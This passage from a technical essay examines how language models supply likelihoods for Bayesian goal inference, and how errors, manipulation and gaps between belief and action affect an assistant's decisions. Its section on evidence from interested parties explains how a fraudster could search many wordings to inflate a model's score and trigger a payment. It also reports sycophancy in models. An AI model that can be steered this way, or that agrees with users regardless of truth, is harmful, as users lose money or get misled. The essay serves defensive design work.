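A threshold of 95% therefore implies that a mistake is 19 times as bad as a success is good. With the assistant's probability, deleting the files is worth 0.953 − 0.047 × 19 ≈ +0.05 points. With the correct probability, it is worth 0.881 − 0.119 × 19 ≈ −1.4 points. The error makes a large expected loss look like a small expected gain. This happens because serious mistakes require high thresholds, and near a high threshold a small error in log-odds greatly changes the expected number of mistakes.

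An error of 1 nat in the opposite direction doesn't compensate, because the posterior is then 73% and the assistant asks a question it would have asked anyway. Over many such messages, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the assistant would act in about 17% of cases and be wrong in 12% of those, more than twice the rate its designers meant to accept.

Checking the posterior after every message makes scoring errors more likely to trigger a wrong action. If the likelihoods are exact, an assistant can check as often as it likes, because a posterior above 95% is right at least 95% of the time. With noisy scores, each check is another chance to cross the threshold by accident. Suppose a user's remarks have nothing to do with archiving or deleting, but each one adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The log-odds then wander at random, and after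 about a dozen remarks, on average, the posterior for one of the goals reaches 95% and the assistant acts on it, though it is right only half the time.

### Goals that can't come back

Exact Bayesian updating can recover from one bad score, but some approximations can't. A particle filter represents a belief by a limited number of guesses, called particles. After each observation, it weights every particle by how likely that particle makes the observation, then draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this tends to discard low-weight particles and copy high-weight ones, which focuses computation on plausible guesses.

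Suppose a robot has 100 particles, 25 for each of four goals, and one bad score makes a request look 6 nats less probable under the true goal than under the others. The true goal's share of the weight falls to 0.08%, and there is a 92% chance that none of its particles survives resampling. Exact updating would bring the true goal back to 71% after four more requests that each favoured it by 2 nats over every rival, but if none of its particles survives, the filter cannot recover it from those requests.

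Koley and colleagues designed their blimp's filter to avoid this. Each particle stays assigned to one destination, so a destination that lost all its particles could never return, and a single misleading cue could cause that loss. The filter therefore keeps a minimum number of particles for every destination and limits how much a spoken command can count against any of them. They did not test the filter without these protections, so the loss of the true destination is predicted from the algorithm, not observed.

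In simulations by Koley and colleagues, the filter recovered quickly from a bad prior. When 40% of the particles started at the destination farthest from the correct one, people needed 1.88 pushes or commands on average, compared with 1.75 when the particles started evenly spread. They explain that the evidence quickly overwrites the prior. This helps if the likelihoods are good, but it also means that a good prior offers little protection against a bad score.

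Another remedy is to create new particles after a collapse. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does this in a filter whose likelihoods come from programs written by a language model. When the particles together fit an observation too poorly, the system generates new ones that agree with the history. This helps when the scores are too low for every particle, but it may not help when only the true goal's score is too low, because the other particles may still fit well enough that the system generates no new ones.

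A likelihood of exactly zero eliminates a hypothesis, even when the update is computed correctly. In one study in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios computed from GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of those from Claude's were infinite, because the model's answers gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. GPT-4o's stated posterior was at least 95% in three quarters of cases and Claude's in 89%, so an assistant that acts at 95% or above would have acted in most cases.

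Those were verbalized probabilities. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, but a system that uses the model can introduce zeros, for example by ruling out every token that isn't among the 20 an interface returns.

### Evidence from someone with an interest

The calculations so far assume that a person's words depend on their goal, not on what they want the system to conclude. Psychologists call the ability to monitor other people's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance (*Under the Influence*, 2026). *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance as linking a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to how far a listener should update. It suggests that some known failures of language models, such as agreeing with users regardless of the truth, reflect a lack of vigilance.

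The likelihood of a message should account for the sender's incentives. Suppose an assistant receives the message "Finance has already approved this payment" and has to decide whether it comes from a colleague or a fraudster. A competent fraudster copies what colleagues write, so the true likelihood ratio is close to 1. But a language model prompted with "The writer is a fraudster" may assign higher probability to the clumsy messages that people quote when they warn others about fraud. If the message's log probability is 3 nats lower after this prompt than after the prompt for a colleague, a 50% prior that the sender is a colleague rises to 95.3%, so the assistant makes the payment.

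A sender with a stake in the decision can also turn random errors into a bias. Suppose the scores for different wordings of a message have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the sender can run the same model, they can try 100 wordings and send the one that scores best. The error in that wording's score will be about 2.5 nats in the sender's favour, enough to move even odds to 92%. With 10,000 wordings, the error is about 3.9 nats, which moves even odds to 98%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they show that an error rate measured on ordinary users can't be used to estimate the error rate for people trying to deceive the system. Papamarkou and colleagues list strategically framed messages among the reasons it is hard to specify a likelihood for free text.

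### One model for the prior and the likelihood

When a language model supplies both the prior and the likelihoods, its errors in the two are likely to be related. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that aligned models attribute more benevolent and less malevolent motives to a whistleblower than people do. The study compared the models' ratings of each motive with estimates read from their internal states. The ratings for self-interest and intent to harm agreed with those estimates, so the low ratings reflected a weak internal signal rather than underreporting of a stronger one. The ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal estimates.

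If such a tendency affected both terms of Bayes' rule, the errors would add in log-odds. Suppose 10% of the people who make a certain request mean harm, and the wording of the request favours harm by 3 nats. The correct posterior is 69%. If the model understates the prior log-odds of harm by 1 nat, the posterior is 45%. If it also understates the log-likelihood ratio by 1 nat, the posterior is 23%. An error in the likelihoods can recur with each later message, while the error in the prior counts only once.

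The study did not measure priors or token likelihoods. It used people's judgments as its standard, and those may be wrong. A designer can still reduce this risk by taking the prior from another source, such as records of how often each goal occurs.

### Do agents act on the beliefs they report?

Even an accurate posterior is of little use if the system doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and let them decline to answer. The models almost never declined, even when their stated confidence implied that answering would lower their expected score. On HLE, a very difficult exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions followed the rule of answering only when confidence is high enough for the penalty in only 12% to 62% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding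 made almost no difference.

Every model's average score on this exam improved when code applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. But all ten averages stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The stated confidence was much too high, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Applying the threshold in code makes the decision consistent with the stated confidence but doesn't correct the errors in that confidence.

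*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests how models' stated probabilities relate to their decisions, without assuming what a model is trying to achieve. Four models gave the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contained all the information the model used about the patient's condition, also knowing the decision wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of only about 5% or 6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

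The paper also tested whether decisions shift consistently towards treating the condition as present when the stated probability rises. Decisions clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the strongest models' decisions.

The gap between a model's estimates and its actions is larger in games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its internal states. In about 95% of repeated two-player games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own move. Llama 3.1 70B achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

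Reasoning reduces the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions but doesn't eliminate it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal states and its preferences from its moves, then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but moved that way anyway. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves on new data.

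Token probabilities and stated confidence also differ in what they predict. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Recalibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. This favours token probabilities for designers who need a number that reflects the evidence, at least for multiple-choice answers, and stated confidence for those who need to predict what the model will do next.

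In structured inference, code can compute the posterior and apply the threshold, so the language model never has to turn a belief into an action. The mismatch between belief and action returns if the system puts the posterior into a prompt and lets a language model choose what to do. In the strategy games, adding the estimated beliefs to the prompt changed the models' moves a great deal but did not consistently earn them more points.

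## How can a system get more reliable likelihoods from a language model?

A designer can ask the model an easier question, read its answer in another form, correct the numbers afterwards, train the model, or have it write a program that computes the likelihoods. Asking an easier question needs no new data, so it is a natural place to start.

### Questions with short answers

*BED-LLM* describes a system that plays Twenty Questions by working out which question would tell it the most. In the version that guesses animals, each turn goes as follows:

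1. The language model lists about 15 animals that might be the answer, from a prompt that asks for variety.
2. The system checks each animal against every earlier answer. It puts the animal and the old question in a prompt and reads the token probability of the answer it received. If that probability is below 0.2, it discards the animal. All the remaining animals count as equally probable.
3. The language model proposes about 15 questions that would divide the remaining animals.
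4. For each question and each animal, the system reads the token probabilities of the possible answers and computes the question's expected information gain.
5. The system asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to the history.

The expected information gain is

gain = H(average of the answer distributions) − average of H(each answer distribution)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both averages run over the hypotheses. Suppose the robot thinks baking and tea equally probable and considers asking "Will you need the oven?" Bakers say yes 95% of the time and tea makers 5%. On average, "yes" has a probability of 50%, so the answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Once the goal is known, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain is 0.71 bits. "Are you in a hurry?" may be just as hard to predict, but if half the people with either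 goal say yes, its gain is zero.

The paper tested this method on 100 animals, and also tested versions with one part changed. With GPT-4o, the success rates after 20 questions were:

| Method | Games won |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93% |
| Ignores uncertainty that remains once the animal is known | 88% |
| Assumes that each animal fixes the answer, and splits the list evenly | 83% |
| Scores animals given answers, instead of answers given animals | 70% |
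| Same candidate questions, but the model picks one by judgement | 70% |
| The model reasons, then asks | 62% |
| The model simply asks | 45% |
| Skips the check against earlier answers | 25% |

The last row shows how unreliable the model's raw beliefs were. In a celebrity game, GPT-4o mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. Scoring the earlier answers under each hypothesis catches such mistakes.

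The version that reversed the factorization also used this check, so its lower score of 70% comes from choosing worse questions. The full method scored 12 to 50 percentage points higher than this version in all 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of target.

### Why score the answer and not the hypothesis?

*BED-LLM* gives several reasons for asking a model how probable an answer is under a hypothesis, rather than the reverse. To compute the information gain, the system can condition answers on hypotheses or hypotheses on answers. It needs a complete probability distribution for whichever it conditions, but only a varied set of samples for the other. Language models are good at producing varied samples of complicated things, such as hypotheses, when the prompt asks for them, but their probabilities for those things are poor. In the paper, most of the 200 guesses sampled from a model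 after two rounds of a celebrity game were a few very famous names, such as Vincent van Gogh. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers are much easier to get right.

Starting from the hypotheses also lets the designer replace the model's prior, in this case with equal weights. It takes less computation too, because the system scores one short answer instead of the full text of each hypothesis. On the animal games, Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours with the full method and 41 hours with the reversed one.

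The same reasoning can favour the reversed factorization. The paper recommends scoring whichever side is simpler, and in the kitchen that is the goal, because there are only a few goals but many more ways to phrase a request. A designer who follows this advice would score each goal given the request, and so depend on the model's own posterior, with the inconsistencies that Imran and colleagues measured.

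A better option is often to make the evidence simple too. If the robot asks whether the person needs the oven, the answer is a single token, which has several advantages over a 20-token request:

- Errors have no room to build up. With an independent error of 0.3 nats per token, the ratio is off by about 0.3 nats instead of 1.3.
- The system can check that the listed answers take up nearly all the probability, and rescale them if they don't.
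- The designer can find out the true rates by asking people. With 100 bakers, the share who say yes has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Nobody can measure the rate of one exact 20-token sentence this way, because it may never occur twice.

The options have to be the ones the person chooses from. In its tests on film preferences, *BED-LLM* offered five lettered answers, the last always "none of the above". Short answers also carry less information than open-ended ones, and people tire of questions.

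Winning at Twenty Questions doesn't show that the system's likelihood ratios are the right size. The system uses the answer probabilities to choose its questions, but it updates its beliefs only by keeping or discarding each hypothesis. If five answers each have a probability of 0.25 for one animal and 0.95 for another, both animals keep the same weight, although Bayes' rule would favour the second by nearly 800 to 1. An animal is discarded if even one answer has a probability of 0.19, and the same check will reject it every time the model proposes it again. One odd answer from a real user could therefore permanently rule out the right animal.

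The method may also be fragile. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reran it on smaller models. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did substantially worse on animals than letting the model ask questions without it. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues then trained the model to ask informative questions, rewarding it for expected information gain and for correct guesses. This more than doubled the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model, which needed less than a twenty-fifth of *BED-LLM*'s computation to run. The same model also improved on a medical diagnosis test that wasn't in its training. But the reward calculates information gain from the model's own likelihoods, and the training doesn't check those likelihoods against people's answers.

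### Tokens, samples or stated numbers

A system can read a likelihood from a language model in several ways, and they don't all estimate the same thing:

| Source | What it estimates | Cost for each goal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How the model continues the prompt | One pass over the text | Splits probability among wordings, and needs access to the probabilities |
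| Repeated sampling | The same, with answers grouped by meaning | Hundreds of answers | Very noisy for rare answers |
| Verbalized probability | The rate the model writes when asked | One answer, longer with reasoning | Rounded numbers, and sometimes exact zeros |
| Prediction errors | How well a hypothesis predicts known data | One prediction per data point | Depends on a noise level that the designer picks |

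Sampling at the model's ordinary settings draws from the distribution that the token probabilities describe, so the resulting estimates have the same biases, with added noise. *BED-LLM* therefore uses token probabilities when they are available. Sampling is useful when a provider hides the probabilities, when the model reasons before it answers, or when many wordings count as one answer.

Sampling noise is worst for the small probabilities that produce strong evidence. In the earlier example, 30% of bakers and 2% of tea makers mention flour, a log ratio of 2.7 nats. Even if a model matched these rates exactly, an estimate from 100 samples per goal would have a standard error of about 0.7 nats, and there is a 13% chance that no sampled tea maker would mention flour, which would make the estimated ratio infinite. With 1,000 samples per goal, the standard error falls to about 0.2 nats. For an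 exact sentence with a log probability of −30 nats, no practical number of samples is enough. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) handles the noise sensibly by counting how often a simulated speaker or listener picks each of three kinds of answer and treating the true rates as unknowns that the counts only narrow down.

The evidence on verbalized probabilities is mixed. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could state a distribution far more accurately than it could sample from it, but the prompt had given it the distribution. In Dixon's experiments with financial text, where the model had to interpret evidence, the probabilities of phrases worked better than verbalized ones. A verbalized rate seems most useful for a simple feature of what people say, such as "Out of 100 people baking a cake, how many would mention flour?"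 The question has to ask for a rate, because asking whether a mention of flour is likely would repeat the problem in AutoToM, where the model gave the same "yes" to actions of very different probability.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) avoids the model's probabilities altogether when it computes a likelihood. Each hypothesis is a description in ordinary language, the model uses it to predict known numerical outcomes, and the log-likelihood is

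−(sum of squared prediction errors) / 2τ

Suppose one hypothesis leads to errors of 1, 0 and 2, and another to errors of 2, 2 and 2. The sums of squares are 5 and 12. With τ = 1, the setting in the paper, the first hypothesis is favored by 3.5 nats, or 33 to 1. With τ = 4, it is favored by only 2.4 to 1. Changing τ works like tempering, so its value should be based on the size of the errors on test data.

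### Learning a correction from reference cases

Temperature scaling can undo a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, but not a distortion that favours some answers over others. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, extends the work on phrase probabilities to a more general correction. It has three parts:

1. The designer lists the possible states and the phrases that express each one. If "urgent review" has a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17, the urgent group gets 0.55.
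2. For a set of training cases, the designer obtains the correct posterior from some source other than the language model.
3. A statistical model learns to turn the grouped phrase probabilities into the correct posterior.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini read 520 invented descriptions of financial markets and chose a letter for favourable, weakening or severely stressed. A formula had generated the descriptions, so the correct posterior was known. In one case, earnings were strong and credit was easy, but volatility was high. The correct probability of a favourable market was 99.3%, but GPT-4.1 mini gave it 35% and gave a weakening market 65%. The error in the log-odds between those two states was 5.5 nats.

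Dixon fitted the correction on 240 descriptions and tested it on 100 others. It reduced the average divergence from the correct posterior by 79.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 75.8% for GPT-4o mini. The most probable state was the right one in 80.8% of GPT-4.1 mini's test readings, up from 65.2%. The procedure also gives a region that should contain the correct posterior 90% of the time. It did so in 94 of the 100 test cases for GPT-4.1 mini and 90 for GPT-4o mini.

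No correction can work if two different posteriors produce the same phrase probabilities. Suppose a model's choice of phrase reflects how strong the evidence is but not which option it favors. Log-odds of 0.8 for urgent treatment and 0.8 against it then produce the same phrase probabilities, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. The designer has to change the prompt or the groups of phrases.

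A milder version of this problem, in which the phrase probabilities depend only weakly on the state, is probably more common. A correction then exists, but it magnifies every error. In one of Dixon's examples, the phrase probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61. This changes the recovered log-odds by 0.04 nats if the phrase log-odds follow the true log-odds one for one, but by 0.84 nats if they move only a twentieth as much.

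Missing phrases cause another kind of uncertainty. If a provider returns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four states, the remaining 0.20 could belong to either of the other two. Dixon carries the full range of possibilities through to the posterior. Setting the missing values to zero would give a precise but unjustified answer.

The method needs training cases with both the phrase probabilities and the correct posterior. The cases must cover the situations where the system will be used, with the same model, phrases and family of prompts. In a simulation, an unnoticed shift caused by the prompt raised the typical error from 0.165 to 0.235, and estimating the shift beforehand reduced it to 0.174.

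Correct posteriors are rarely available for a kitchen, but records of what people turned out to be doing can replace them. A model trained with log loss to predict the recorded goal from the phrase probabilities estimates the same posterior. It needs more cases, because each record gives only one goal instead of a probability for every goal.

The correction produces a posterior, so a system has to divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get a likelihood ratio. Using the posterior odds as the ratio would count the prior twice. If 80% of the people in the training cases were baking, the prior odds were 4 to 1. A corrected posterior of 90%, or 9 to 1, then gives a likelihood ratio of 9/4, or 2.25.

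### Training the model

Training can also change the probabilities that a model produces. Qiu and colleagues introduced one approach, Bayesian teaching, in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. The assistant has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are at most 625 possible sets of preferences, so ordinary code can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Bayesian teaching trains a language model to imitate the recommendations from this calculation, including its early mistakes, rather than to choose the flights that the user preferred.

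Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two kinds of training in Gemma 2 9B. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, and the one trained on true preferences 69%. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This measure favours the first model, because it was trained on the same calculation used to score it. The advantage may still be real, because nobody could predict the user's true choice from the evidence in the first rounds. Training on that choice therefore teaches the model some noise, while the Bayesian recommendation depends only on what the assistant could know.

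Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal states, then used code to choose the flight that best fitted those preferences. Agreement rose from 84% to 86% for the model with Bayesian training and from 69% to 78% for the other model. The other model's internal states evidently contained information about the user that its own choices didn't fully reflect, which is a reason to leave the final calculation to code.

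The token probabilities were still too extreme, with both models putting more probability on their chosen flight than the exact calculation did. Wagner and Abend would predict this, since each training example contained one recommended flight and no probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flight recommendations and left other tasks to later work.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models' output probabilities to match a given distribution. Each prompt was a request for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. In one version of the training, the model learns the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the possible outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first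 digit should be 1 with probability 0.5, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. In the other version, the model trains on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

Both versions worked about equally well in 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 families of distributions not used in training, training reduced the typical distance between the sampled and correct distributions by a factor of two to four. No sampling temperature gave the untrained models both valid outputs and as good a fit as the trained models had. Across four rewordings of the prompt, the trained models' worst result was better than the untrained models' best.

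The training transferred to ordinary language, but unevenly. When asked to name a random city, animal or similar item, Qwen3 14B spread 90% of its probability over an average of 3.5 first tokens before training and 536 after the first version of the training. The share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49%. Most models got better at writing multiple-choice questions with the correct answers distributed evenly over four positions, but Llama 3.2 3B got worse. Many models also became worse at arithmetic problems.

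A broader distribution is not necessarily more accurate. There is no correct frequency for a "random city", so the test can't show whether the 536 tokens have the right probabilities, and none of these experiments measured a likelihood ratio between two goals. The most useful result for structured inference may be that training on plain samples did as well as training on exact probabilities. A designer can't know the exact probability of each request from a person who is baking, but can record real requests along with the speakers' goals. Each recording is a sample from the distribution that the robot needs. BIP-ALM improved with fine-tuning on simulated actions, and fine-tuning on these recordings would apply the same remedy to human speech.

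### Letting the model write the likelihood as a program

A language model can also write a probabilistic program, which specifies in code the distributions assumed to generate the data. A general-purpose algorithm, rather than the language model, then estimates the unknown quantities from data. In the kitchen example, the program might give each goal its own rates for mentions of flour, milk or a bowl, and the algorithm would estimate those rates from recordings.

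Such a program can run without crashing and still be wrong. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, had language models write programs for neutrally worded tasks, and 15% to 47% of the programs that ran fit the data poorly. One standard mistake is to assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, when the real counts vary much more. Ordinary software tests caught none of the errors, because they only check that the program runs and returns numbers of the right form.

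Xu and colleagues instead used checks that statisticians apply to any Bayesian model:

- A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted program and compares them with the real data, for example in their spread or in the number of zeros.
- Simulation-based calibration invents data from known parameters and tests whether the program recovers those parameters as often as it should.
- Diagnostics for the fitting algorithm show whether it explored all the plausible values.
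- Held-out predictive density measures how much probability the program gives to data it has not seen.

These checks detected 88% of 200 programs with deliberate errors when a correct program was available for comparison, and falsely flagged 2% of correct programs. Without a correct program, they detected 62%, or 78% when software also fitted a small library of standard models for comparison. Simulation-based calibration alone can't detect a mismatch with reality, because all its data come from the program under test.

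The checks also helped models repair their programs. For errors that are invisible in the code, GPT-5.1 fixed 33% when it was told only that something might be wrong, and 92% when it saw the results of the checks. Telling a model that its program had passed the ordinary tests could make it fix fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 25% when told this and 75% without any feedback.

For a likelihood, the designer has to run these checks separately for each goal. A program that ignored the goal and always predicted the average rate of mentioning flour would pass a check on the pooled recordings but fail one on the tea makers alone. Using such programs also requires a person or another language model to turn speech into features such as "mentions flour", which loses any further information in the exact wording.

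Reasoning models with access to code may be able to do Bayesian updating without an outside program, as Filbry and colleagues argue. They still need the right likelihood, and the only way to check that is to compare it with data.

### A test to run before use

Whichever method a designer chooses, they should test the log-likelihood ratio, because it enters the posterior. The test needs recordings of people whose goals are known, and these recordings should not have been used in choosing the prompts, corrections or training. The test can consist of five measurements, all in nats.

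1. **Known cases.** For each recording, compute the log ratio s between two goals. Then fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the true goal:

   log-odds of baking = prior log-odds + a + b × s

If the ratios are right, a is 0 and b is 1. A nonzero a means a constant bias towards one goal, and b below 1 means the ratios are too extreme. Suppose a = −0.7 and b = 0.4. A computed ratio of 6 nats, or 403 to 1, should then be only 1.7 nats, or 5.5 to 1, so the error is 4.3 nats.
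2. **Empty evidence.** Remarks that have nothing to do with the goal, such as "thank you", should have log ratios close to zero. Scoring them needs no labelled data and quickly exposes a prompt that favours one goal whatever the person says.
3. **Paraphrases.** The system can reword the description of each goal in ten ways, keep the request fixed, and take the standard deviation of the log ratio. If it is large, averaging over prompts may help.
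4. **Reversed factorization.** The system can ask the model for the probabilities of the goals before and after the request, and compare the change in log-odds with the log ratio. In the earlier example with flour and milk, the gap was 1.17 nats. The known cases can show which of the two numbers is wrong.
5. **Shuffled evidence.** The order of answers to unrelated questions should not matter. The system can score them in several orders, leaving the earlier answers in the prompt, and compare the total log ratios.

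About 200 recordings are enough to measure a constant bias with a standard error of roughly a quarter of a nat, if the typical posterior is near 90% and b is close to 1. The designer needs many more for rare but decisive evidence. The regression should also include whole conversations, with s summed over all the requests in each. If b is close to 1 for single requests but much lower for conversations, the system is probably counting shared evidence or shared errors several times.

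These results can help set the threshold for acting. A threshold of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.9 nats. If rewording the goals changes the log ratio with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a cautious designer could require 4.9 nats before the robot acts. Then a wording that inflates the log ratio by two standard deviations would not make the robot act when the probability is really below 95%. Below 4.9 nats, the robot can ask a question with a short answer.

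The test applies to one version of one model. A provider's update can change the probabilities a model returns for the same prompt, so Dixon kept the original probability records from the market experiments. A designer who relies on a hosted model has to repeat the measurements whenever the model changes.
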